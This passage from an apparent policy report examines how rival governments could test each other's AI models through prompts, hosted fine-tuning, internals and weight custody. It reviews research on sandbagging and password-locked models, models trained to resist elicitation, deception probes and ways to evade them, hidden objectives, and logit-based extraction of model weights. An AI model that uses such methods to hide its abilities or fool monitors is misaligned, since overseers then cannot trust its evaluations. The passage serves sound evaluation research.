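An evaluation usually needs far fewer exchanges than the largest of these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to cover the 40,000 messages of a full o1 cyber run in about 20 minutes. Smaller campaigns are closer in size to an evaluation. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February amount to fewer than four such runs. The table of clean attempts shows that a test meant to rule out one-in-a-million failures would need as many messages as a distillation campaign, and about twice Alibaba's alleged total if the tasks were long.

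A message cap well below the volume of the reported campaigns would not rule out useful distillation either. Anthropic says its own research showed significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it didn't give a minimum. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects, so a developer could not make an account safe just by limiting it to harmless topics.

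Traffic from a government evaluation can look the same as traffic sent for other purposes. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to write hacking challenges, had a leading American model solve them, and collected the answers. Up to that point, this is roughly what a government does in a cyber evaluation. The difference is how the transcripts are used afterwards, which the developer can't see. Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up on it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results, then moved to models it considered less protected. A test account with reduced safeguards would remove that obstacle.

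One argument for granting access to released models is that the extra loss seems small. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies already collect answers from released American models by the million, and a supervised account would add almost nothing. The same argument doesn't apply to unreleased models. Anthropic reported that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a few weeks' head start would presumably be valuable. Anthropic also said it had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. A pre-release account would open a source of answers that the alleged campaigns had not reached.

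Visible chain of thought is probably the hardest kind of query access to grant. It helps evaluators tell whether a model refused a task or could not do it, but Alibaba's campaign also allegedly sought it from Claude. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make copied transcripts less useful for training. An evaluator who received only the summary would lose some of the same information.

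### What the developer could learn: the test questions

The evaluator's prompts go to the developer's servers. A serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to include questions about particular pathogens and steps. These questions reveal which steps the evaluating government considers difficult, and perhaps what its scientists know. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks, noting that judging the danger to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

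Anthropic's September report shows how much a developer can learn from its customers' prompts. Anthropic found a grant application for work at a state-associated laboratory with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application had reached Claude through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, but Anthropic could still read its hypothesis, experimental design and planned doses. In another case, a researcher hid the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague. Anthropic still worked out what kind of toxin and virus were involved and that the project belonged to a national research programme. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts.

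Anthropic shares such findings with the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate. A Chinese evaluator would have to assume that its questions could reach American intelligence, and an American evaluator testing a Chinese developer's model would have to assume that its questions could reach Chinese intelligence.

The developer also learns how the evaluator tests. Techniques for eliciting a model's best performance can help the developer improve the model. A well-designed test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure progress. Once the developer has the questions, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which ruins the test for the next model.

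Evaluators can reduce the exposure by asking about less sensitive subjects. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing models for false or biased content, which reveals few secrets. But both governments have said they worry about terrorists misusing AI, and those tests wouldn't measure that risk. An evaluator could also hide its real questions among thousands of ordinary ones, if its message allowance were large enough. Researchers have built early versions of testing environments that keep the questions private from the developer, though these require more access than a prompt box provides.

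### Limits on the account and what they cost

A grant between rivals would almost certainly come with conditions, the simplest being a cap on queries. A cap limits distillation, but it also weakens the statistical evidence testers can gather. With 40,000 messages and up to 100 per attempt, testers can count on only 400 attempts, and a record without a single failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.75%. They would also spend many of those messages learning how to prompt the model. If that took half of them, the bound would double to 1.5%. A cap does little to hinder a search for abilities that show up easily, since one success is enough to show that the model has the ability.

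A promise not to retain prompts protects the evaluator's questions only if the developer keeps it, which the evaluator can't check from outside. The developer would also find the promise hard to accept because it uses its logs to detect misuse. Anthropic lists the abuse of zero-retention accounts among the ways that state-linked researchers evade its controls. Deletion also removes evidence. If an evaluator announced that a model had helped to design a weapon, the developer would have no record to check the transcript against, and other countries would have to decide whom to believe. One possible compromise would be for the developer to delete the text but keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, a short code that could later show whether anyone had altered the transcript.

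Developers can also restrict an account to named testers, with background checks, audit trails and logins that expire. These controls make it harder for an individual to leak answers, but they don't stop a government from passing the transcripts to its own AI companies. A short list of approved people may leave out the specialist who would have found the right prompt. The names are sensitive too, since a rival could learn from a list of a government's biological weapons testers who works on the subject. The more precisely a developer can identify the testers, the more easily it can treat them differently from other users, which makes a clean result harder to believe.

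## Fine-tuning access: training the model further

A tester who can only send prompts cannot reliably tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. With fine-tuning access, the tester can train the model on the task and see whether its score rises. This has generally worked better than prompting in experiments on models built to hide their abilities, although in 2026 two research teams built models that resisted some forms of fine-tuning.

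### How hosted fine-tuning works

Some AI companies have sold fine-tuning as a service in which the customer never receives the model. An evaluator could use the same kind of service. Based on OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, the steps would be:

1. Write a training file of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give.
2. Upload the file to the developer.
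3. Start a training job, specifying the model, the file and the training method.
4. Send prompts to the resulting model under its new name, and score the answers.

The training itself runs on the developer's machines. For each example, the software calculates how probable the model makes the desired answer, one token at a time. The usual loss function is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(t_i)

where p(t_i) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the desired answers, and N is the number of tokens. L is zero if the model is certain of every token and grows as the desired tokens become less likely. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect L, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

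The developer can leave the original model unchanged and train a much smaller set of numbers, as Microsoft does with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA keeps the 16.8 million original numbers fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables. If those are 32 numbers wide, they hold about 262,000 numbers in total. The "copy" that the evaluator queries may therefore be the original model plus a small add-on, and the evaluator receives neither.

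The evaluator also depends on the developer to keep the trained model running. OpenAI keeps customers' fine-tuned models available only until it retires their base models. It is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users. A government that wanted to repeat a disputed test a year later would need the agreement to guarantee that the trained model stays available.

The evaluator also cannot watch the training, so a dishonest developer could skip it or train a weaker model instead. As a partial check, the evaluator could put a few harmless invented facts in the training file and then ask the trained model about them. Correct answers would suggest that the developer had trained some model on the file, but not that it was the model due for release.

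Companies supply the UK and US institutes with reduced-safeguard models. This differs from fine-tuning access because the developer does all the training, and the evaluator shares no training data and has no say in the method.

Evaluators have more control over fine-tuning when they write their own loss function than when they use the hosted service. They can train the model towards anything they can express as a number, including a change in its internal activations. But the developer would then have to run a rival's code on the machines that hold the weights.

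### Why training gives a better upper estimate

Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Training avoids much of this search. The tester shows the model a good answer, and the software calculates which changes to the weights make such answers more likely. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to testing a building under loads heavier than it will ever carry.

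The result is still an estimate. It may be too high if training taught the model something it didn't know, or too low if training damaged the model or failed to bring out an ability. The amount of training helps to separate these cases. One worked example can't teach a model much biology, so a large jump after one example suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

For a closed model that customers can only prompt, a fine-tuned score may overstate the danger from ordinary users. But a rival government wants to know what the model could do for the state that controls the developer, and that state could have the model trained further at any time. The fine-tuned score is more relevant to that question, though it may still be too low because it leaves out gains from better tools and very large training runs.

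### The early experiments

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

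On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. They concluded that this weakened evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude.

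They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reinforce. These models did not resist further training. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to imitate a developer who deliberately hides abilities from auditors and might build a model that breaks when someone trains it further.

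*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models: prompts containing worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues also hardened some models with circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal activations, as well as its words, to differ when the password is missing. These models resisted prompting on coding tasks but not fine-tuning, according to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

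Che and colleagues studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge rather than hide it. They took a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, and used eight methods to remove its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. Saving versions during training gave them 64 models, and they added one from an earlier study. They then attacked all 65 with five methods that work through prompts and six that change the model's weights or activations.

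The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. After unlearning, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The strongest prompt attacks raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%. The strongest attacks on the weights or activations brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but unlearning had left it barely able to write fluently.

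The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then contributed its own prompt attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The comparison is unusually direct, but it rests on one small model and one subject, and both the unlearning and the test were simpler than anything a government would face.

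### UK AISI's auditing game

An evaluator testing a rival's model would not know whether it was hiding capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic staff, recreated that uncertainty. One team chose the tests and prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

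To make the task hard, the first team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so that their mistakes looked natural. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the three harmless models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages mid-answer. The third, Yew, was a small model padded out to look larger.

The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models on up to 16 examples. The table shows their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

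| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly without training and two with it, and even two is worse than chance. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers. Before they could train the models, the testers wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for release. Prompting misled them most, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did when given irrelevant prompts, including Bible verses. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, and the testers didn't trust them.

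Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on one correct example of the tested task brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers. But the testers ran out of time to do this for Oak's hacking challenges, so that result comes from an analysis after the game. Harmless models sometimes improved too, by ten percentage points in one case, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

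An evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do, and for that it doesn't matter much whether the earlier low score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prioritize training that brings out full performance. However, this training can also raise the score above what the model could do before. Oak improved by about 35 points after training on one example, but by only 13 when given its password, so some of the gain was probably new learning.

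The testers held the weights, which is deeper access than a hosted service gives, but a hosted service could also train on 16 or fewer examples. Time was the tighter limit. A government with fine-tuning access for only a week might not finish one careful round.

### Models trained to resist training

The first team in UK AISI's game played a malicious developer but did not try to make its models resist fine-tuning. Two studies in 2026 came closer to doing that.

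Jang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, whose weakness is that it can only reinforce what the model tries. One common method gives the model several attempts at the same problem and scores each attempt against the group:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the spread of rewards. If the model makes the same poor attempt every time, no reward differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. The researchers trained models to avoid good attempts on biosecurity and AI research tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning and kept their performance on related tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless examples of good work quickly recovered the hidden ability.

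Finke and colleagues trained a model to find flaws in computer code but not report those that a weaker reviewer would miss. The original model found 71% of the hard flaws in the test set. A password-locked version reported under 1% when asked, 39% after ten rounds of prompting by another AI, and 31% after brief training on ordinary chat unrelated to code. The same chat training cut the original model's score to 32%, so the locked model had recovered nearly all the ability that remained. Crude training can therefore undo sandbagging while also damaging the ability being tested.

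Their most resistant model reported none of the hard flaws under any prompting, and only 3% after the same chat training. It still withheld most of them after six times as much training. At eight times, it reported 40% and still handled the easy flaws well. With more training than that, its answers became incoherent. Training on the weaker model's attempts at the task itself overcame the resistance with less training.

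An evaluator with a strict limit on training could easily have stopped too early and reported that the model was weak. The model's written reasoning would have shown otherwise, because the model usually named the flaw there before leaving it out of its answer. The testers in this experiment couldn't see that reasoning, but a government with access to the model's chain of thought could.

Finke and colleagues knew which elicitation methods their model would face and trained it to resist several of them. A developer hosting a rival's fine-tuning would be in much the same position after the first round, because it would have all the evaluator's training files. The experiments suggest that resistance is hard to build and that enough training overcomes it, but they involve small research teams and modest models, and a large company with state backing might do better.

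### What each side gives away

The granting side creates a version of its model without working safeguards and lets a rival query it. The trained version may also be better at the dangerous task than the original, as Oak was after one example. As with a reduced-safeguard model, the rival could distil the model's answers or ask it for help. The developer can limit the number of jobs, cap the prompts and delete the trained model afterwards, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. Charnock and colleagues add that fine-tuning can teach evaluators about harmful abilities and ways around a model's safeguards.

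The evaluating side has to upload its training data. The most direct way to find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon is to train it on correct answers to questions about biological weapons. Query access already reveals which questions a government considers important, and fine-tuning would also reveal the answers. The developer would then have a model trained on those answers, which it could keep using.

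The evaluator could choose less sensitive material, but would be less likely to succeed. This table's middle column is an inference from how hosted training works.

| What the evaluator supplies | What the developer learns | Results in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the dangerous task | The answers | One example was enough for both sandbaggers in UK AISI's game |
| Correct answers to a different, harmless task | Little | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak, which hid only one skill |
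| Ordinary chat | Nothing sensitive | Undid several earlier test models, but not the toughest one at similar doses |
| Scores for the model's own attempts | Which attempts were right | Often worked in 2024, failed against Jang and colleagues' models |

The training material that gives away the least is also the easiest for a hostile developer to defeat. Developers would probably hide one dangerous skill rather than make the whole model look weak, and Oak's case shows that harmless examples may not bring out a skill hidden this way. The evaluator's best protection is that it may need very few examples. A government might find one or two that are sensitive enough to be a fair test but already known to the other side.

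Good examples may not exist if the model is better at the task than the evaluator's experts. Ryd and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem by training sandbagging models first on a weaker model's work and then on its judgements. Finke and colleagues report that this method recovered almost all the hidden ability of password-locked models, but none of those models had been trained to resist.

### Would a reduced-safeguard model do instead?

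A developer could object that fine-tuning access is unnecessary because it could instead supply a model that never refuses. The evaluator would then see the model's full ability without uploading any secrets, and the developer wouldn't have to run training jobs for a foreign state.

Training a model to stop refusing reveals a hidden ability if refusals are the only thing hiding it. They weren't in UK AISI's game, where Taylor and colleagues trained both sandbaggers to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the hidden tasks did not improve and often got worse. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', had found that such training could bring out hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

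The same problem could arise without dishonesty. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model only to stop refusing openly might lead it to underperform quietly instead. A developer could then supply a model it sincerely believed was unrestricted, and the evaluator would record a low score that neither had reason to doubt.

Between rivals, the evaluator also has to trust the developer's account of what it supplied. Hosted fine-tuning reduces that dependence because the evaluator chooses the training material and can see how the score changes. But the developer could still substitute a different model, and no amount of fine-tuning that model would reveal what the real one could do.

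The two kinds of access work best together, with the evaluator fine-tuning a version of the model that has already lost its refusals. Adding fine-tuning may create fairly little extra risk for a government that supplies a reduced-safeguard model, because it has already let its rival query a model without safeguards. Most of the added risk falls on the evaluating government, which has to decide whether a more reliable score is worth showing a rival its training data.

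## Internals access: reading activations, gradients and token probabilities

An evaluating government that doesn't want to upload sensitive training data could ask to look inside the model instead. Its testers would then mostly check whether the model's written answer matches what it has computed. Researchers have built detectors that do this well on test models, but they often fail on new kinds of deception. Even the most limited form of internals access, a list of token probabilities, can reveal part of a model's design to a rival.

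### A toy model with three words

Suppose a toy model has only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and its last layer produces two activations, which are 2 and 1 for a given prompt. To get each token's logit, the model multiplies the activations by that token's row in a fixed table of weights and adds the products. The row for "maybe" is −1 and 1, so its logit is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. The softmax function then turns the three logits into probabilities.

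| Token | Weights | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 2 | 70.5% | −0.35 |
| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 25.9% | −1.35 |
| maybe | −1, 1 | −1 | 3.5% | −3.35 |

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. Interfaces usually report this form, partly because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

A gradient depends on which result the tester chooses to examine. For the log-probability of "yes", the gradient is 0.33 for the first activation and −0.29 for the second. Raising the first activation from 2 to 2.1 would raise the log-probability by about 0.03, and raising the second would lower it. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, and testers can use gradients to find the ones that mattered most to an answer.

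### Token probabilities, the borderline case

Testers get token probabilities through the same interface as the answers, and some companies have offered them to ordinary customers, usually for only the few most likely tokens. But these probabilities are computed from the last layer's activations by a fixed formula, so they reveal something about the model's internals.

Log-probabilities are most useful for measuring rare outputs. A tester who can only collect answers needs about 3 million attempts without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in a million. With log-probabilities, the tester can write out a dangerous answer and have the model score it in one prompt. If the answer has ten tokens with a log-probability of −1.4 each, the total is −14, or a probability a little under one in a million.

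The score covers only that exact wording, though, and a model could give the same help in thousands of other ways. If the model reasons before it answers, the score also depends on that reasoning, so testers would still have to sample the reasoning many times. Testers also need an interface that scores text they supply. OpenAI offered this but later removed it, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

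### Probes and steering

The most common internals tool is the probe. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes one way to build a probe for deception:

1. Collect pairs of texts about the same fact, one honest and one written under an instruction to deceive.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations at the tokens that state the fact.
3. For each layer, fit a formula w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them and b is a constant. The fitting makes the result high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones.
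4. Apply the formula to every token of a new answer and average the results.

A single linear probe may not be enough to detect deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate patterns of activations that encoded deception, depending on the model. Its probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but exceeded 90% accuracy on some larger models that reason before answering.

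Evaluators can also change activations, which researchers call steering. They run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, take the difference between the activations, and add that difference to the model's activations while it answers another prompt. In principle, this could help evaluators test models that behave better when they recognise a test. They could contrast prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like ordinary use, then steer the model towards ordinary use and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

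### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known evidence for deeper access comes from an exercise that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran in March 2025. They gave a model the goal of exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

Three of the four found the goal, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The team that failed was the one limited to the model's interface, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

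The result doesn't isolate the effect of internals access, though it is often cited in favour of it. Access to the training data alone could have been enough to find the goal. Only one team was limited to the interface, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

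With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. A second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as raw text. The next two best tools had the model write the user's side of the conversation or forced its answer to begin with chosen words.

Five tools that used internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool steered the models towards honesty and cut overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

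Rival governments could use these methods because a developer can let testers continue raw text or fix the first words of an answer without showing them any activations. The methods' advantage over internals tools might shrink with better investigators. In one case an internals tool pointed to the right subject, competitive programming, but the agent still missed that the model was writing code to fit the specific tests. A human specialist might have followed the clue.

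Results from test models may also be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training can leave obvious traces, which would make their models easier to investigate than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 test models with planted habits and found that a tool for translating activations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their original general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Crude training that damages a model may therefore have the opposite effect, making internals tools look weaker than they are.

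### Lie detectors on larger models

Sometimes the text of an answer can't show whether it is true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, studied eight versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it denied when asked. Each version also denied goals it didn't have, so the same sentence could be a lie from one version and the truth from another.

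One team trained probes on more than 150,000 transcripts and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would score 50%. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last. In June 2026, Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving, who made seven of the models, had found probes ineffective in the same setting. The newer results are encouraging, but the two teams reached opposite conclusions within months of each other.

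Token probabilities did about as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had told the truth, and compared the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most elaborate probe, which read six layers. If that result holds for other models, an evaluator could get much of the benefit of probing without seeing any hidden layers.

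The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. When the prompt identified a business customer, one of the probes caught 94% of the model's lies about this goal, with 2% false alarms. When the prompt identified a free user, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in its free-user role. A developer who knew which account a rival's evaluator was using could keep a hidden behaviour inactive on that account, and a probe would probably miss it.

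Detectors also perform worse on lies unlike those they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight models that were sometimes instructed to lie. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, in which a model under pressure chose an answer it would not otherwise give, probes on two of the models did no better than chance. Adding activations from more layers sometimes made the results worse.

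False alarms are a problem even for good detectors. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified claims by AI agents. But with the alarm set to go off on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Suppose a detector had these rates on 10,000 single answers, of which 100 were deceptive. At the first setting it would flag about 57 deceptive answers and 198 honest ones, and at the second, 19 and 99. A government that accused a rival's model of lying because of one such alarm would usually be wrong. The UK AISI testers therefore had good reason to distrust their probes when harmless models set them off.

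The *AgentDecept* probe evaluated Google's Gemini by reading the activations of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's transcripts. It didn't use Gemini's internals, so an evaluator with only query access could do the same, but the method can detect only what leaves a trace in the text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on several Chinese open-weight models, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which such models often repeat the Chinese government's position. The probes separated truthful from false answers with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. This test is more realistic than one in which researchers plant the deception, although the labels came from an American model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

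### What output scores give away

In the toy model, the logit for "maybe" equals the logit for "no" minus the logit for "yes" on every prompt, because the model computes all three logits from only two activations. An outsider who saw the logits for a few prompts would notice the pattern and conclude that the last layer is two activations wide.

Carlini and colleagues applied the same reasoning to real models. The logits are z = W·h, where h is the list of last-layer activations and W is the final table of weights, with one row per token and one column per activation. If an outsider collects the logits for many prompts as the columns of a table Q, then Q = W·H, where H holds the activations for those prompts. The rank of Q, the smallest number of its columns that can be combined to produce the rest, can't exceed the width of the last layer, and with enough varied prompts it almost always equals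 that width. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the rank stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

An outsider can use the same data to recover W itself, but only multiplied by some unknown square table. In the toy model, for example, doubling every weight in W and halving both activations would leave the logits unchanged, so an outsider can't tell the two versions apart.

Commercial interfaces didn't show all the logits. OpenAI's showed the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, read their scores, and repeated this until they had a score for every token. They tested the method on five models with OpenAI's permission.

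| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered the final table only for the first two models and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, though their raw measurement was around 4,600, which they assumed errors had inflated.

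Recovering a model's final table of weights from token probabilities exposes only a small part of the model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this table has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. But the table's width gives a rough indication of the model's overall size, which a rival would like to know before release. Giving a government test account full token probabilities would also make this extraction possible again, after the companies blocked it for everyone else.

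Activations from every layer would probably leak much more about a model than its final scores do, because an outsider who sees what enters and leaves each layer could try to copy the layers one at a time instead of working backwards through the whole model. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers have used gradients to copy very small networks almost exactly, but those methods don't work on production language models. Charnock and colleagues still consider activations and gradients the greatest security risk among the types of access they compare.

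The leak is also useful to the evaluator. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the pattern in the scores works as a signature, because it differs even between versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. An evaluator could record the signature in the first week and check in the third that the developer hasn't switched models. If the public version also provides enough token probabilities, the evaluator could check after release whether the company is selling the model it submitted for testing. However, a signature can't show that the developer submitted the right model in the first place. A developer can also disguise the model's width by adding false dimensions to the output, a defence that Carlini and colleagues propose.

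### Running the evaluator's code on the developer's machines

Internals tools can run while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Between rivals, a test could work as follows:

1. The evaluator writes a program that specifies the prompts, the layers to read and the calculation to perform, such as a probe's formula.
2. The developer inspects the program and runs it alongside the model.
3. The program reads the activations and reduces them to a few scores.
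4. The developer checks the output and sends it to the evaluator.

A limit on output size would protect the weights well. If the program returned one four-byte score for each of 3,000 transcripts, its output would be 12 kilobytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so smuggling it out through the scores would take almost 6 million such runs.

Developers could also release summaries of the activations instead of the raw numbers. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, and their probes still worked well on familiar lies. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. A developer could therefore offer summaries of only that layer for a modest number of transcripts,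 which would give a rival far less to copy than full activations.

Remote execution protects the evaluator less well. The developer would see the probe and could train the model to avoid setting it off. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found that training against a lie detector could make a model honest or just teach it to evade the detector. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer to load the right model, run the program unchanged and return the true scores.

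Access to a model's internals can help evaluators detect some cheating by developers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They used 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two groups. A detector given only the final answers did no better than guessing. Its average AUROC rose to about 0.69 when it was given the logits and all the hidden layers. The layer nearest the input added information that the middle layer did not. The improvement was modest, the models were very simple, and the simulated developer did not try to forge the activations.

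An evaluator could also use the rank argument to catch careless forgeries. If the interface returned both the last-layer activations and the logits, a single fixed table would have to connect them for every prompt. But a developer who loaded a complete, weaker model would pass this check and every other one described here, because all the numbers would come from a real model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only the highest rules out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. A secure enclave might eventually prove which program and model had run.

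The alternative is to send testers to the developer's offices. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A rival government's testers probably could not expect better terms.

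## Who holds the weights: the evaluator, the developer or a guarded machine

If the developer holds the weights, the evaluator has to trust it to load the right model and return the true results, whether the evaluator sends prompts, training files or probes. A government with its own copy of the weights could test in private and check the results itself, but the developer could never be sure of getting the copy back. Other arrangements keep the weights in a room or a machine that neither side fully controls. The most advanced of these, the secure enclave, has worked in small trials between friendly organisations. However, its guarantees depend on American-designed chips, which Beijing has little reason to trust.

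The table describes what each arrangement would mean between rivals. Its entries are inferred from how the arrangements work, since no rival governments are known to have tried any of the first four.

| Where the copy is | Who could seize the machine | What the evaluator still has to trust | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the evaluating government's premises | The evaluating government | That the developer supplied the right model | Permanent loss of control over the weights |
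| At the developer's site, with visiting testers | The developer and its government | The developer's machines and software | Whatever the visitors see, hear or smuggle out |
| In a third country or jointly guarded room | The host country | The host and the equipment | Theft by the host or the other side |
| In a secure enclave | Whoever houses the machine | The chip maker | A dishonest chip maker or a physical attack |
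| Published for anyone to download | Nobody in particular | Very little | All control, by its own choice |

### What a copy adds

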